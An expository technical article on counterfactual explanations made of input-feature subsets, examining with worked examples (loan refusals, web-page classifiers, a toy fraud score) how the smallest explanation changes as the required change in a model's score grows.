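# How the smallest counterfactual explanation changes with the size of the required change

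## What is a counterfactual explanation made of input features?

A counterfactual explanation of a predictive model's output identifies something in the input that, had it been different, would have changed the output. In one family of these explanations, the thing identified is a set of input features. Replacing the values of all the features in the set changes the output, but replacing only some of them does not. For a rejected loan application, the set may contain only the amount requested. For a web page that an advertising filter has blocked, it may contain half a dozen words.

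Here, a model is a function that takes a description of one case, the *instance*, and returns a number, the *score*. An instance could be a loan application, a web page or a prompt. Its description is made up of *features*, the parts that someone can replace separately, such as a column in a table, a word, a sentence or a region of an image. A system makes a decision by comparing the score with a *decision threshold*.

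Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, work through an example using records from Lending Club, a platform for loans between individuals. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of a sample of 71,938 loans, using twelve features that include the loan amount, the monthly instalment, the applicant's income and the length of the credit history. The score is the estimated probability that the borrower will default, and their simulated system refuses credit when it exceeds 23%. The system refuses applicants at both 24% and 60%, so a feature can change the score substantially without changing the decision.

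Few models can run with a feature missing. Removing the information in a feature therefore means setting the feature to a *replacement value*, such as zero or its average over the population.

### From documents to any decision system

This kind of explanation began with text. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014; an early version is the March 2011 working paper *Explaining Documents' Classifications*), Martens and Provost studied a problem in online advertising, where firms pay to keep their advertisements away from pornography and hate speech. They had 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, and a vocabulary of 73,730 words. A linear classifier got 96.2% of the test pages right but was hard to interpret. A list of its most heavily weighted words needed more than 2,000 entries to account for even half of the flagged test pages.

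So the researchers looked at each page separately to find which words its classification depended on. One page, which contained 89 distinct words that the model used, had a score of 0.895. The model classifies any page with a score above zero as adult. Deleting "searches", "nude", "domain" and "adult" lowers the score to −0.011, which changes the classification, so those four words are the explanation.

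Fernández-Loría and colleagues thought that some later authors were wrong to treat the method as suitable only for documents. Their generalisation mostly concerns the value that replaces a removed input. Martens and Provost set a removed word to zero, which makes sense for a word count but much less for an income. If the replacement can be any value that suits the application, such as the mean or the most common value, the same definition covers numbers and categories. The decision also doesn't have to come from one model. A firm might multiply the estimated probability of a purchase by its estimated size and send a promotion when the result is high enough. The explanation then names the inputs that drive the promotion, whichever model uses them.

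Other researchers applied the idea to other kinds of data. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, describe a model that predicts a user's gender from the films they have watched. They explain a prediction of "male" by listing three films; if these were removed from the user's data, the model would no longer predict "male". *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) applies the definition to segments of a photograph. When certain segments are removed, a classifier that had labelled the picture "warplane" labels it "wing". Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, treat the words or sentences of a prompt as features. They mostly replace these features with underscores instead of deleting them,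 because the underscores indicate to the language model that text was there.

### The two conditions

Let x be the instance and C(x) = c the system's decision about it. Write x(E) for the instance after every feature in the set E has taken its replacement value. Then E is an explanation if and only if:

1. C(x(E)) ≠ c: replacing the whole set changes the decision.
2. C(x(E′)) = c for every proper subset E′ of E: replacing only part of the set does not.

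A set that meets the first condition is *valid* (Fernández-Loría and colleagues call it "causal"). A valid set that also meets the second condition is *irreducible*.

Validity alone is a weak condition. If an applicant with average values for all twelve features would get the loan, then the set of all twelve is valid for every refusal but useless as an explanation of any. The second condition excludes sets that contain unnecessary features. In an example from Martens and Provost, a page changes class once "hate" and "furious" are removed. Removing "hate", "furious" and "never" also changes the class, but "never" contributes nothing to the explanation.

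The second condition covers all proper subsets, not only those with one feature fewer. Suppose that replacing feature a alone flips the decision, replacing any two of a, b and c does not, and replacing all three does. Someone who tested {a, b, c} by restoring one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that it is irreducible. This can happen only if the features interact in the model. Martens and Provost added a pruning step to guard against reducible sets and never saw it needed in their experiments, but Ramon and colleagues warn that a search that stops early can still return a set with unnecessary features.

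### Irreducible and smallest

An instance can have several irreducible sets of different sizes. For example, a model might add up three features, with a contributing 5 to the score and b and c contributing 3 each. Each feature's replacement value is zero, and the decision changes once the score is 6 or less.

| Features replaced | Score | Decision changes? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11 | no |
| a | 6 | yes |
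| b | 8 | no |
| c | 8 | no |
| b, c | 5 | yes |
| a, b | 3 | yes |
| a, c | 3 | yes |
| a, b, c | 0 | yes |

Five sets are valid. Only {a} and {b, c} are irreducible, since each of the other three contains {a}. Of these two, only {a} is a *smallest explanation*, an irreducible set with the fewest features. Martens and Provost call irreducible sets "minimal" and smallest ones "minimum-sized", terms that are easy to confuse.

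The same pattern appears in the Lending Club data. For one refused application for $28,000, Fernández-Loría and colleagues list all six irreducible sets of features, using averages as replacement values. Replacing the loan amount, which is $16,122 above average, is enough by itself to reverse the refusal. Replacing income ($9,065 below average) and credit history (92 months below average) is also enough, but only if both are replaced. Income also forms a pair with the monthly instalment and with each end of the applicant's credit-score range, and it appears in one set of three. Income is therefore in five of the six explanations but not in the smallest, so an applicant who saw only the smallest would not learn that income mattered.

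The explanation depends on the replacement values. In a second run, the researchers fitted a regression to applicants whom the system would approve, then replaced each feature with the value the regression predicted from this applicant's other features. The requested amount was only $123 above its predicted value, so replacing it had almost no effect. Income was $32,568 below its predicted value, and income alone became the only explanation. The model, the applicant and the decision threshold were the same in both runs, but the researchers compared the applicant with the average borrower in the first and with similar successful applicants in the second.

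### Feature subsets and counterfactual points

Many people know counterfactual explanations in another form. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who earns £30,000, does not get a loan, and would have got it with an income of £45,000. Here the explanation is a second input, complete with new values, that lies close to the first and produces the desired output. To find it, they search for the input x′ that minimises

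λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the model, y′ the target score and d a measure of distance between inputs. They raise the weight λ until f(x′) is near enough to y′.

Such a *counterfactual point* may differ slightly from the original in every feature. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race. They then looked for the smallest change that would bring a student's predicted score from 0.54 down to the average of 0. By squared Euclidean distance, the nearest point had a grade average of 3.5 instead of 3.7, an exam score of 47.9 instead of 48.0, and a race value of 0.9 instead of 0, although race in the dataset is either 0 or 1. They next used a distance that sums the absolute changes, each scaled by the feature's typical spread, and allowed race to be only 0 or 1. The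 nearest point then differed only in the exam score, which fell to 32.4.

The choice of distance can thus produce a point that differs from the original in only a few features, and those features form a set. But the search still chooses their new values. When the explanation is a feature subset, the new values are fixed beforehand, and the search only determines which features take them.

Some definitions fall between these two, naming a set of features without specifying their new values. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a contrastive explanation as a set of features for which *some* combination of new values changes the class. The smallest such sets correspond to the closest counterfactual points when distance is the number of features changed. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) defines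 a stricter kind, called a "necessary reason", for which *every* combination that alters all the features in the set must change the class.

A toy classifier from Amgoud and Cooper's paper shows the difference. It picks an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. If the day is hot instead, it picks the beach, but if the day is mild, it still picks the cinema. So {temperature} is a valid set if at least one new value has to change the choice, but not if every new value has to. If the replacement value is fixed, {temperature} is valid when that value is "hot" but not when it is "mild".

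When replacements are fixed, adding a feature to a valid set can make the set invalid, because the extra replacement may push the score back up. This can't happen when features may take any value, because the added feature can keep its old value.

Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing explainers supply new values instead of naming the part of the instance to change. The labels don't reliably distinguish the two kinds of explanation. A survey by Vidal and Ferry (2026), *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, lists counterfactuals under "feature-subset explanations" but defines a counterfactual as the closest point. Below, "explanation" means an irreducible set of features under fixed replacement values.

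### The model's behaviour and the required change

An explanation of this kind is a causal claim about what the system does when its inputs change. Anyone who can run the system can check the claim by changing the inputs, but it may not hold for causes in the world. For example, one of Martens and Provost's explanations for an "adult" classification includes the word "welcome". The word does not make a page pornographic, but the model had learned to associate it with adult content from entrance pages that greet visitors and ask them to confirm their age. In the loan example, replacing the loan amount with the average tests the model on a loan that nobody could take out. The monthly instalment stays at its old level, but every loan in the sample has the same interest rate and term, so a real borrower who asked for less would also pay less each month.

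The first condition of the definition requires the decision to change, which determines how far the score has to move. If f(x) is the score, t is the decision threshold, and the decision changes once the score is at or below t, then a valid set must lower the score by at least f(x) − t. This distance is the *required change*, Δ. For the web page with four words in its explanation, Δ was 0.895. Another page in the same test had a Δ of only 0.229, yet its smallest explanation has seven words. A third had a Δ of 1.048, and six words were enough. Because the pages contain different words, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the distance from the effect of the page.

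To separate them, we have to hold the instance fixed and vary Δ. We can do this because the two conditions apply to any required change, whether or not a change of that size flips the decision. Do the features that suffice for a small change still appear in the smallest set for a large one, or do others replace them?

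## How is the required change stated, and who sets it?

Researchers state the required change in at least five ways. The table applies each to the three-feature model from the previous section, which gives the instance a score of 11. Replacing feature a lowers the score by 5, and replacing either b or c lowers it by 3.

| Requirement | Condition on the set E | Example | Drop needed | Is replacing a enough? |
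|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class flip | f(x(E)) ≤ t | t = 6 | 5 | yes |
| Target score | f(x(E)) ≤ y* | y* = 4 | 7 | no |
| Minimum drop | f(x) − f(x(E)) ≥ Δ | Δ = 3 | 3 | yes |
| Percentage drop | f(x(E)) ≤ (1 − p) · f(x) | p = 50% | 5.5 | no |
| Leaving an interval | f(x(E)) lies outside f(x) ± δ | δ = 4, so 7 to 15 | more than 4 (or a rise of more than 4) | yes |

For a single instance, every form in the table except the interval is equivalent to a drop of size Δ in the score. A class flip needs Δ = f(x) − t, a target score needs Δ = f(x) − y*, and a percentage drop needs Δ = p · f(x). The forms stop being equivalent when someone applies one rule to many instances. In the Lending Club simulation, an applicant with a default probability of 24% is one percentage point from the threshold, and an applicant at 60% is 37 points from it. Halving the score would take a drop of 12 points for the first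 and 30 for the second. A flat ten-point drop would be far more than the first applicant needs for approval and far less than the second needs.

The scale of the score also matters. Many classifiers compute log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and then convert them to a probability p. A class flip is the same event on both scales, but the same drop in probability can be a different drop in log-odds. Falling from 0.99 to 0.89 lowers the log-odds by 2.5, while falling from 0.55 to 0.45 lowers them by only 0.4. A percentage change also needs a score with a meaningful zero, so it would make little sense for the web page scores in Martens and Provost, which can be negative.

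Some targets penalise overshooting. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*, Rizki, Lekbour and Renton explain a network that predicts properties of molecules. Their features are the connections between atoms, and "replacing" a connection means switching it off. They ask for a prediction of (1 + α) times the original, within a tolerance τ. In the three-feature model, a target of 8 with a tolerance of 0.5 would accept {b} but reject {a}, because {a} lowers the score to 6. On 1,000 test molecules, they tried to shift the predicted polarizability, which measures how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electron cloud. They succeeded for 98.9% when the target change was −25%, 89.7% at −50%, 86.4% at +25% and 70.7% at +50%. The criterion for success was fairly loose, since the successful explanations at −50% had an average relative error of 0.36.

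Many searches for counterfactual points penalise distance from the target rather than requiring the score to reach it. Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, contrasts two formulations. One minimises the distance from the original input and requires the error relative to the target to be at most ε. The other minimises Wachter and colleagues' weighted sum of error and distance, with the weight λ fixed in advance. Kinjo gives three reasons why the second is common: the constrained problem is often hard to solve, it may have no solution, and λ expresses how much shortfall the user will tolerate. But λ then determines how far the score moves. Take a model with one input and f(x) = x, a starting score of 0, a target of 10, squared error and absolute distance. The minimum is at x = 10 − 1/(2λ), so the search stops at 5 when λ is 0.1 and at 9.5 when λ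 is 1. Raising λ step by step, as Wachter and colleagues do, avoids this, but somebody must again choose a tolerance.

### The formal version for regression

Logic-based work on explanation began with classifiers, where a change of output means a change of class. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, extends it to regression with a *similarity predicate*. An input x′ counts as similar to the instance x if

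|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set for which some combination of allowed values produces an output that is not similar to the original. If δ = 0, any change in the output counts.

Marques-Silva's example is a small regression tree with three inputs. The inputs x₁ and x₂ can be 0 or 1, and x₃ can be 0, 1 or 2. If x₁ = 1, the output is 0.5. If x₁ = 0, the output is 0 unless x₃ = 1, in which case it is 4.5 when x₂ = 0 and 2.25 when x₂ = 1. The instance is (1, 1, 2), so its output is 0.5. Working through the tree for every δ gives one explanation at a time:

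| δ | Contrastive explanation | Output it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | {x₁} | 0 |
| from 0.5 to just under 1.75 | {x₁, x₃} | 2.25 |
| from 1.75 to just under 4 | {x₁, x₂, x₃} | 4.5 |
| 4 or more | none | – |

Marques-Silva sets δ to exactly 0.5 and gives {x₁} as the only explanation. This is a slip, because changing x₁ moves the output by exactly 0.5, which the definition counts as similar. The answer is right for any smaller δ. Such ties are a hazard with trees, which produce only a few distinct outputs, so it matters whether the requirement is "more than" or "at least". The direction of the change also matters, because the larger changes in the table are all rises. Someone interested only in drops would find {x₁} for δ below 0.5 and no explanation for δ of 0.5 or more.

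A fixed replacement value can miss these larger changes, much as "mild" missed the change of outing in Amgoud and Cooper's example. If every feature's replacement value is 0, no set of features moves the output by more than 0.5. If x₃'s replacement value is 1 instead, {x₁, x₃} moves the output by 2.25 again.

If the features may take the replacement values, any set that is valid under fixed replacement contains a contrastive explanation, because those values achieve the required change. The smallest contrastive explanation is then never larger than the smallest explanation under fixed replacement, and it can be smaller. It describes the most the features could change the output, whereas fixed replacement describes a single comparison.

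A contrastive explanation names features to change but doesn't give the new values that would work. Ignatiev and colleagues propose a "conjunctive counterfactual explanation" that includes those values, along with any original values that must stay the same to guarantee the change. In one of their examples, a classifier outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1, so the instance (1, 0, 0) gets a 0. Both {x₂} and {x₃} are contrastive explanations, but setting x₃ to 1 guarantees the new class whatever happens to the other features, while setting x₂ to 1 guarantees it only if x₁ stays at 1.

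An explanation can also start from the features that stay the same. In *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Regression Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues look for conditions that keep the output inside a chosen interval whatever else changes. Their example model predicts how much a bank will lend, and it predicts $2,000 for a married, self-employed applicant who earns $2,200 a month. Keeping the prediction between $1,750 and $2,250 takes conditions on both income and employment. For the wider interval of $1,500 to $2,500, it is enough that income stays above $2,000, because changing employment status alone can lower the prediction only to $1,650. Changing income alone can lower it to $500, which is outside both intervals.

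In their experiments, Audemard and colleagues set the interval's width as a share of the range of outputs the model's trees could produce. Requirements can then be compared between a model of house prices and a model of bicycle rentals, which a fixed δ would not allow. For daily bicycle rentals, widening the interval from 0.5% to 2.5% of the range on each side cut the average number of conditions from 10.9 to 4.0.

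### When δ is a probability

The letter δ also appears in definitions where it has nothing to do with the size of a change. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*, study *δ-relevant sets*, which other researchers had introduced. A set S is δ-relevant if

Pr(the class stays the same | the features in S keep their values) ≥ δ,

where the remaining features take random values, with every combination equally likely. If δ = 1, the features in S guarantee the class. A lower δ allows exceptions in return for a shorter list.

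For example, in the classifier from Ignatiev and colleagues, keeping x₃ at 0 for the instance (1, 0, 0) preserves the class in three of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂, so {x₃} is δ-relevant for any δ up to 0.75. For a δ of 0.9, x₂ has to stay at 0 as well. Raising this δ makes the requirement on the kept features stricter, whereas raising Marques-Silva's δ loosens it, because more outputs then count as similar and fewer features have to stay fixed.

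Adding a feature to S can lower the probability, as Izza and colleagues point out for the general case. Here, keeping x₁ at 1 as well as x₃ at 0 reduces it from 0.75 to 0.5, because x₂ alone then determines the class. None of these probabilities measures how far a score moves. A set could meet a δ of 0.95 even if the score varies widely, as long as it rarely crosses the decision threshold.

### The objection that thresholds are brittle

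Nobody has to decide how large a change in a classifier's output counts. But a regression model's output can shift with the slightest change of input, so without a minimum required change in output, a counterfactual could be practically identical to the original. Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*, argue that setting a minimum creates a new problem. In their example, the output rises with a single input, and the nearer of two candidate points meets the lower of two thresholds but not the higher. If the other candidate is far away, choosing the higher threshold selects a much more distant counterfactual.

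Suppose the output rises by 10 as the input moves 1 unit, stays flat until the input has moved 9 units, and then rises again. If the required change is 10, the smallest counterfactual is 1 unit away, but if it is 10.1, the smallest counterfactual is more than 9 units away. Spooner and colleagues see no way to choose between such thresholds in advance. They also object that all outputs beyond a threshold count equally, no matter how far they overshoot it.

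The jump in this example comes from a real flat stretch in the model. Someone with a good reason to require 10.1 gets the right answer, even if it is distant. But with regression there is often no such reason, and a person who sees only one of the two counterfactuals can't tell that the other was so close.

Their remedy is to give each output a value that changes smoothly, which they call a *potential*. To find a rise, they let z = (y − f(x))/w, where y is the new output and w is a width that the user picks, and set z to 0 if the output has fallen. The potential is

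z² · exp(−z²).

The value is 0 at the original output, peaks when the output has risen by exactly w, and then declines. It is 53% of its peak when the output has risen by half of w, 98% at 90% of w, and 20% at twice w.

The search can therefore give partial credit to changes that fall just short of the target, and it still returns a result when the target is out of reach. In one experiment, a model predicted the duration of New York taxi trips, and the researchers looked for changes that would lengthen the prediction for a 0.41 km ride on a Monday morning. The search could change the distance, hour, weekday and number of passengers within set limits. For a target of +100%, it reached +56.7% by changing three inputs and +57.9% with no limit on how many it changed. A brute-force calculation confirmed that some targets were impossible, and for those a strict threshold would have produced no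 counterfactual.

The inputs that changed also depended on the target. When the search could change up to three inputs, it changed only the distance for +10%. It changed the distance, weekday and hour for +20% and +50%, and the distance, weekday and passengers for +100%. However, the weekday and hour were hardly necessary for the +20% target, because changing the distance alone reached +19.6% when the search could change only one input.

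The user still has to choose w, which is a required change under another name. In a second experiment, on a model that predicts whether someone has a high income, Spooner and colleagues set w to the distance between the person's score and 0.5, the classifier's boundary, where the model favours neither class. For the taxi rides, they simply picked 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%.

The potential also doesn't remove the cut-off entirely. In the example with the flat stretch, the peak is still beyond that stretch when w is 10.1. The potential at the nearby point is 99.98% of the peak value, but whether the point is acceptable depends on a tolerance, since Spooner and colleagues accept any output whose potential is within a fraction ε of the maximum. Explanations made of feature subsets need a cut-off even with a potential. A potential can rank the sets, but a set is irreducible only if it achieves the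 change and none of its proper subsets do, so we have to decide whether each one achieves the change.

### Who supplies the number

The organisation that runs a deployed decision system has already set a decision threshold, and each instance's Δ follows from that. The threshold may not reflect much thought. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues note in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* that classifiers often use 0.5. But an explanation of the decision still has to use the threshold, because it determines what happens to people.

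A model that predicts a price or a duration has no such boundary. An analyst can divide its outputs into classes and then use methods made for classifiers, but Audemard and colleagues warn that the dividing lines can be more or less arbitrary. Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026) want to explain insurance premiums to the people who pay them. In *From Explaining to Enabling*, they require the predicted claims to fall between 0 and an upper limit, which they treat as set outside the method. An insurer might take this limit from the edge of a price band, and a customer might work back from the premium they can afford. These limits would often differ, and so might lead to different explanations of the same premium. Where a model's output is random, as with many language models, the requirement has to refer to an average or a frequency.

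US credit law bears on this choice but does not settle it. Regulation B requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, either in the notice or on request. In the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit-scoring system. A lender can identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", or below the average of all applicants. Any other method that gives substantially similar results is also acceptable.

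Here is an invented case in which factor scores add up to a total and the pass mark is 100:

| Factor | This applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 32 | 30 |
| Credit history | 30 | 33 | 45 |
| Existing debt | 35 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 85 | 100 | 115 |

This applicant's main shortfall is income when compared with people who barely passed, but credit history when compared with all applicants. In an additive system, the shortfalls against people who barely passed add up to roughly the applicant's distance from the pass mark, which is the Δ of the refusal (here 15 points). The shortfalls against all applicants add up to 30 points, which has no particular connection to the decision.

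Neither method produces a minimal set, because the lender ranks the factors and does not have to check whether changing the listed ones together would have changed the outcome. In the comparison with people who barely passed, for example, raising the income score to 32 brings the total only to 97. The CFPB does not fix the number of reasons, though it considers a list of more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

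### Margins beyond the boundary

Some researchers want the score to go past the threshold by a margin. A search for the nearest counterfactual tends to stop right at the decision boundary, as Maragno and colleagues explain. Someone who follows the advice almost exactly, but falls slightly short of the recommended salary, may then be refused again. Their method therefore requires

h(x′ + s) ≥ τ for every deviation s with ‖s‖ ≤ ρ,

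where h is the score, here one that has to rise, τ is the decision threshold and ρ is the size of the deviations that the user wants to be safe from. The result is a whole region of inputs that get the favourable decision, from which the person can choose.

The model may also change. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) considers retraining the model with a different random seed, different settings or different training data. It calls a counterfactual δ-robust if, with probability at least δ, the counterfactual remains effective under a model drawn at random from the possible results of retraining. The δ of a δ-relevant set is also a probability, but it refers to a change of inputs rather than a change of model.

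Fernandes Machado and Huang add a margin because the prediction may be wrong. For one flood-insurance customer in their data, moving the insured contents to the upper floors lowers the predicted loss ratio from 0.46 to 0.31. But the upper end of the 80% prediction interval after the move is 0.56, which is higher than the original prediction. They therefore require the upper end of the interval, not just the prediction, to meet the target. They prove that this never reduces the change a customer must make and may increase it. On a test sample of synthetic driving data, only 0.2% to 3.8% of the recommendations from four search methods met this requirement. Their guarantee applies to people drawn from the same population as the data used to calibrate the intervals. It does not extend to a counterfactual that an algorithm picked for its low prediction, because that is not a random draw from the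 population.

A fixed margin m on the score raises the required change from Δ to Δ + m. A margin based on prediction intervals grows where the model's predictions are less certain, so no single Δ can represent it.

Margins make most sense for people who plan to act on an explanation and need the result to hold. They are less suited to explaining why a system made a particular decision, because the larger required change can bring in features that the decision did not depend on. Even a tiny margin can have this effect. The four-word explanation for Martens and Provost's web page takes the score only 0.011 past the threshold. With a margin of 0.02, those four words would no longer be enough, even though the page, the classifier and the decision have not changed.

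## What happens to the minimal set as the required change grows?

The *score drop* of a set S is the amount by which replacing its features lowers the score:

g(S) = f(x) − f(x(S)).

A feature set S is valid for a required change Δ when g(S) ≥ Δ. The *minimum size* k(Δ) is the number of features in the smallest valid set. That set is irreducible because its proper subsets have fewer features and so can't be valid. Therefore, k(Δ) is also the size of the smallest explanation. The instance, the model and the replacement values stay fixed, so each set has one score drop and only Δ varies.

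Fernández-Loría and colleagues give a scoring function that is small enough to check by hand. It has three features, each 0 or 1:

f = A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁·A₃ + 10·A₂·A₃.

Suppose a bank scores card transactions for fraud. Features 1 and 2 are warning signs, each worth 1 point, or 11 points if the card is abroad. Feature 3 records whether the card is abroad and adds no points by itself. In the instance, all three features are 1, so the score is 22. The replacement value is 0.

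| Features replaced | Score left | Score drop g(S) |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 11 | 11 |
| {2} | 11 | 11 |
| {3} | 2 | 20 |
| {1, 2} | 0 | 22 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 21 |
| {2, 3} | 1 | 21 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0 | 22 |

The score drops from changing single features don't add up to the drop from changing them together. Changing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 11 points and changing feature 3 alone lowers it by 20, but changing both lowers it by only 21, because both single drops include the same 10 points that come from the combination of the two features.

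### The four regimes

In terms of score drops, S is an explanation exactly when

(largest drop of any proper subset of S) < Δ ≤ g(S),

where the empty set has a drop of 0. Each set is therefore an explanation over a single unbroken range of Δ, or over none. For {1, 2}, the best proper subset reaches 11, so the range runs from just above 11 to 22. For {1, 3}, feature 3 alone reaches 20, which leaves only the range from just above 20 to 21. The set of all three features is never an explanation, because {1, 2} already achieves the full 22.

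Putting these ranges together gives four regimes:

| Required change Δ | Explanations | Smallest explanations | k(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 11 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1}, {2}, {3} | 1 |
| above 11, up to 20 | {3}, {1, 2} | {3} | 1 |
| above 20, up to 21 | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | 2 |
| above 21, up to 22 | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | 2 |
| above 22 | none | none | – |

Feature 3 has the largest effect of any single feature, almost twice that of either of the others. Replacing it alone is enough for any change up to 20. Between 20 and 21, it must be replaced along with another feature, and above 21 it is in no explanation. This is because replacing feature 3 leaves 2 points, one from each warning sign. Removing both points requires replacing both signs, which leaves feature 3 with nothing to multiply.

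Features 1 and 2 are each a smallest explanation for required changes up to 11. Neither is in the smallest explanation between 11 and 20, and both return above 20. So a feature can leave the smallest explanation and come back, although a set that stops being an explanation never becomes one again.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues include only the last of the four regimes in their paper. The other three are calculated here from the same function. In the paper, the system keeps its decision as long as the score is at least 1, so the score has to drop by more than 21 to change it, and {1, 2} is the only explanation. If the decision also changed at a score of exactly 1, a drop of 21 would be enough, and any of the three pairs would explain it.

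### What holds for any model

Raising Δ can only remove valid sets. If Δ₁ is smaller than Δ₂, any set that achieves a drop of Δ₂ also achieves a drop of Δ₁. The smallest valid set for Δ₂ is therefore also valid for Δ₁, so it can't have fewer features than the smallest valid set for Δ₁. In symbols, k(Δ₁) ≤ k(Δ₂).

The minimum size is a whole number, so it can rise only in jumps. To find where they occur, let G(j) be the largest drop that any set of at most j features achieves. Then j features are enough exactly when Δ ≤ G(j). In the fraud example, G(1) is 20, while G(2) and G(3) are both 22, so k(Δ) rises from 1 to 2 once Δ exceeds 20 and never reaches 3.

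The minimum size can jump by more than one. Suppose a score is 10 if at least one of three features is present and 0 otherwise. Replacing one or two features leaves the score at 10, so k(Δ) is 3 for every required change up to 10. The smallest explanations can also change while their size stays the same, as happens at required changes of 11 and 21 in the fraud example.

The required drop also has a ceiling, which is the largest drop that any set achieves. If the required drop is above the ceiling, no set is valid and no explanation exists. If it is at or below the ceiling, at least one set is valid, and the smallest valid set is an explanation. A required drop above the ceiling is therefore one reason why a decision may have no explanation of this kind, a possibility that Fernández-Loría and colleagues mention.

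Replacing every feature with its average may not produce the largest possible drop in the estimated risk of default. In the Lending Club data, the applicant who asked for $28,000 had a debt-to-income ratio slightly below average. A high ratio counts against applicants in this model, so raising the ratio to the average would increase the estimated risk. The largest drop comes from replacing only the features that count against the applicant and leaving the ratio unchanged.

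Under fixed replacement values, replacing more features does not always lower the score further, and none of these arguments assumes that it does. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) treat several kinds of explanation as one problem, that of finding a smallest set S with v(S) ≥ δ, where v is the probability that the set keeps or changes the model's output. They prove that adding a feature never reduces v when v is an average over all inputs, though it can when v describes a single prediction.

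The score drop g can behave in the same way. Another function from Fernández-Loría and colleagues is

f = A₁ + A₂ − 2A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3A₁A₂A₃,

which gives a score of 1 when all the features are 1. Replacing feature 1 with 0 lowers the score to 0, but replacing feature 3 as well brings it back to 1. For a required change of 1, {1} is valid and {1, 3} is not. The proofs above still apply, because they compare two required changes for the same set and never rely on a larger set doing at least as well as a smaller one.

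### Large explanations contain small ones, but not the reverse

Every explanation E for a large change contains an explanation for any smaller change. E also achieves the smaller change, but some of its features may no longer be necessary. Among the subsets of E that achieve the smaller change, including E itself, one with the fewest features has no proper subset that also achieves it, so it is an explanation for the smaller change.

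In the fraud example, {1, 2} explains a drop of 22 and contains {1}, which explains a drop of 10. But the explanation inside E is not always a smallest one. For a drop of 15, the only explanation inside {1, 2} is {1, 2} itself, although {3} also explains that drop and is smaller.

The converse is false, because an explanation for a smaller change may not be part of any explanation for a larger one. {3} is the unique smallest explanation for a drop of 15, but no explanation for a drop of 22 contains feature 3. Adding features to {3} reaches 22 only when all three are included, and feature 3 is then unnecessary. You can always find an explanation for a smaller drop by removing features from {1, 2}, though perhaps not the smallest one.

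Sometimes the explanation for a larger change does combine the explanations for a smaller one. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe another refused applicant, for whom replacing either the loan amount or the income with its average is enough to reverse the refusal. They then imagine a stricter bank, with a decision threshold 2.5 percentage points lower, and an applicant who can change only these two features. Neither change is now enough alone, so the two single-feature explanations become one explanation with both features. Replacing either feature alone therefore lowers the estimated probability of default by at least the original Δ, but by less than Δ plus 2.5 percentage points. Whether larger explanations combine smaller ones in this way depends on the structure of the model.

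Researchers in feature selection, who look for the inputs a classifier needs to be accurate, met a similar problem decades ago. In *Note on optimal selection of independent binary-valued features for pattern recognition*, Toussaint (1971) gave a counterexample to the idea that the best subset of features must contain the best single feature. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues (2012) explain in *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* that a procedure that starts with the best single feature and only adds more can therefore miss the best pair.

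The fraud example has the same pattern. The best single feature is 3, which lowers the score by 20, but the best pair is {1, 2}, which lowers it by 22. However, feature selection measures a classifier's error over a whole population, whereas g(S) measures the change in one instance's score.

Kuncheva and colleagues also show that the second feature can help more than the first. In their example, the better of two features reduces an error of 0.30 by 0.08, and adding the other reduces it by a further 0.097. Score drops can follow the same pattern, so the first few values of G(j) are a poor guide to how many features a larger change will take. In the fraud example, the second feature adds only 2 points to the best drop. In the example where any one of three features keeps the score at 10, the best drop stays at zero until the set includes all three.

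### How many explanations there are

As Δ grows, k(Δ) can only stay the same or rise, but the number of explanations can rise or fall. In the fraud example, the number goes from 3 to 2, back to 3, and then to 1. Raising Δ can remove an explanation that no longer produces a large enough change, but it can also create explanations. When {3} stops being valid just above Δ = 20, the sets {1, 3} and {2, 3} no longer contain a smaller valid set, so both become irreducible.

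With more features, the number of explanations can vary much more. Suppose a score is the sum of twelve features, each contributing 1 point, with replacement values of 0. For a drop of 1, each feature is an explanation by itself, so there are 12. For a drop of 6, any six features form an explanation, so there are 924. For a drop of 12, the only explanation is the full set. No model with twelve features can have more than 924 explanations at one required change, because no explanation can contain another.

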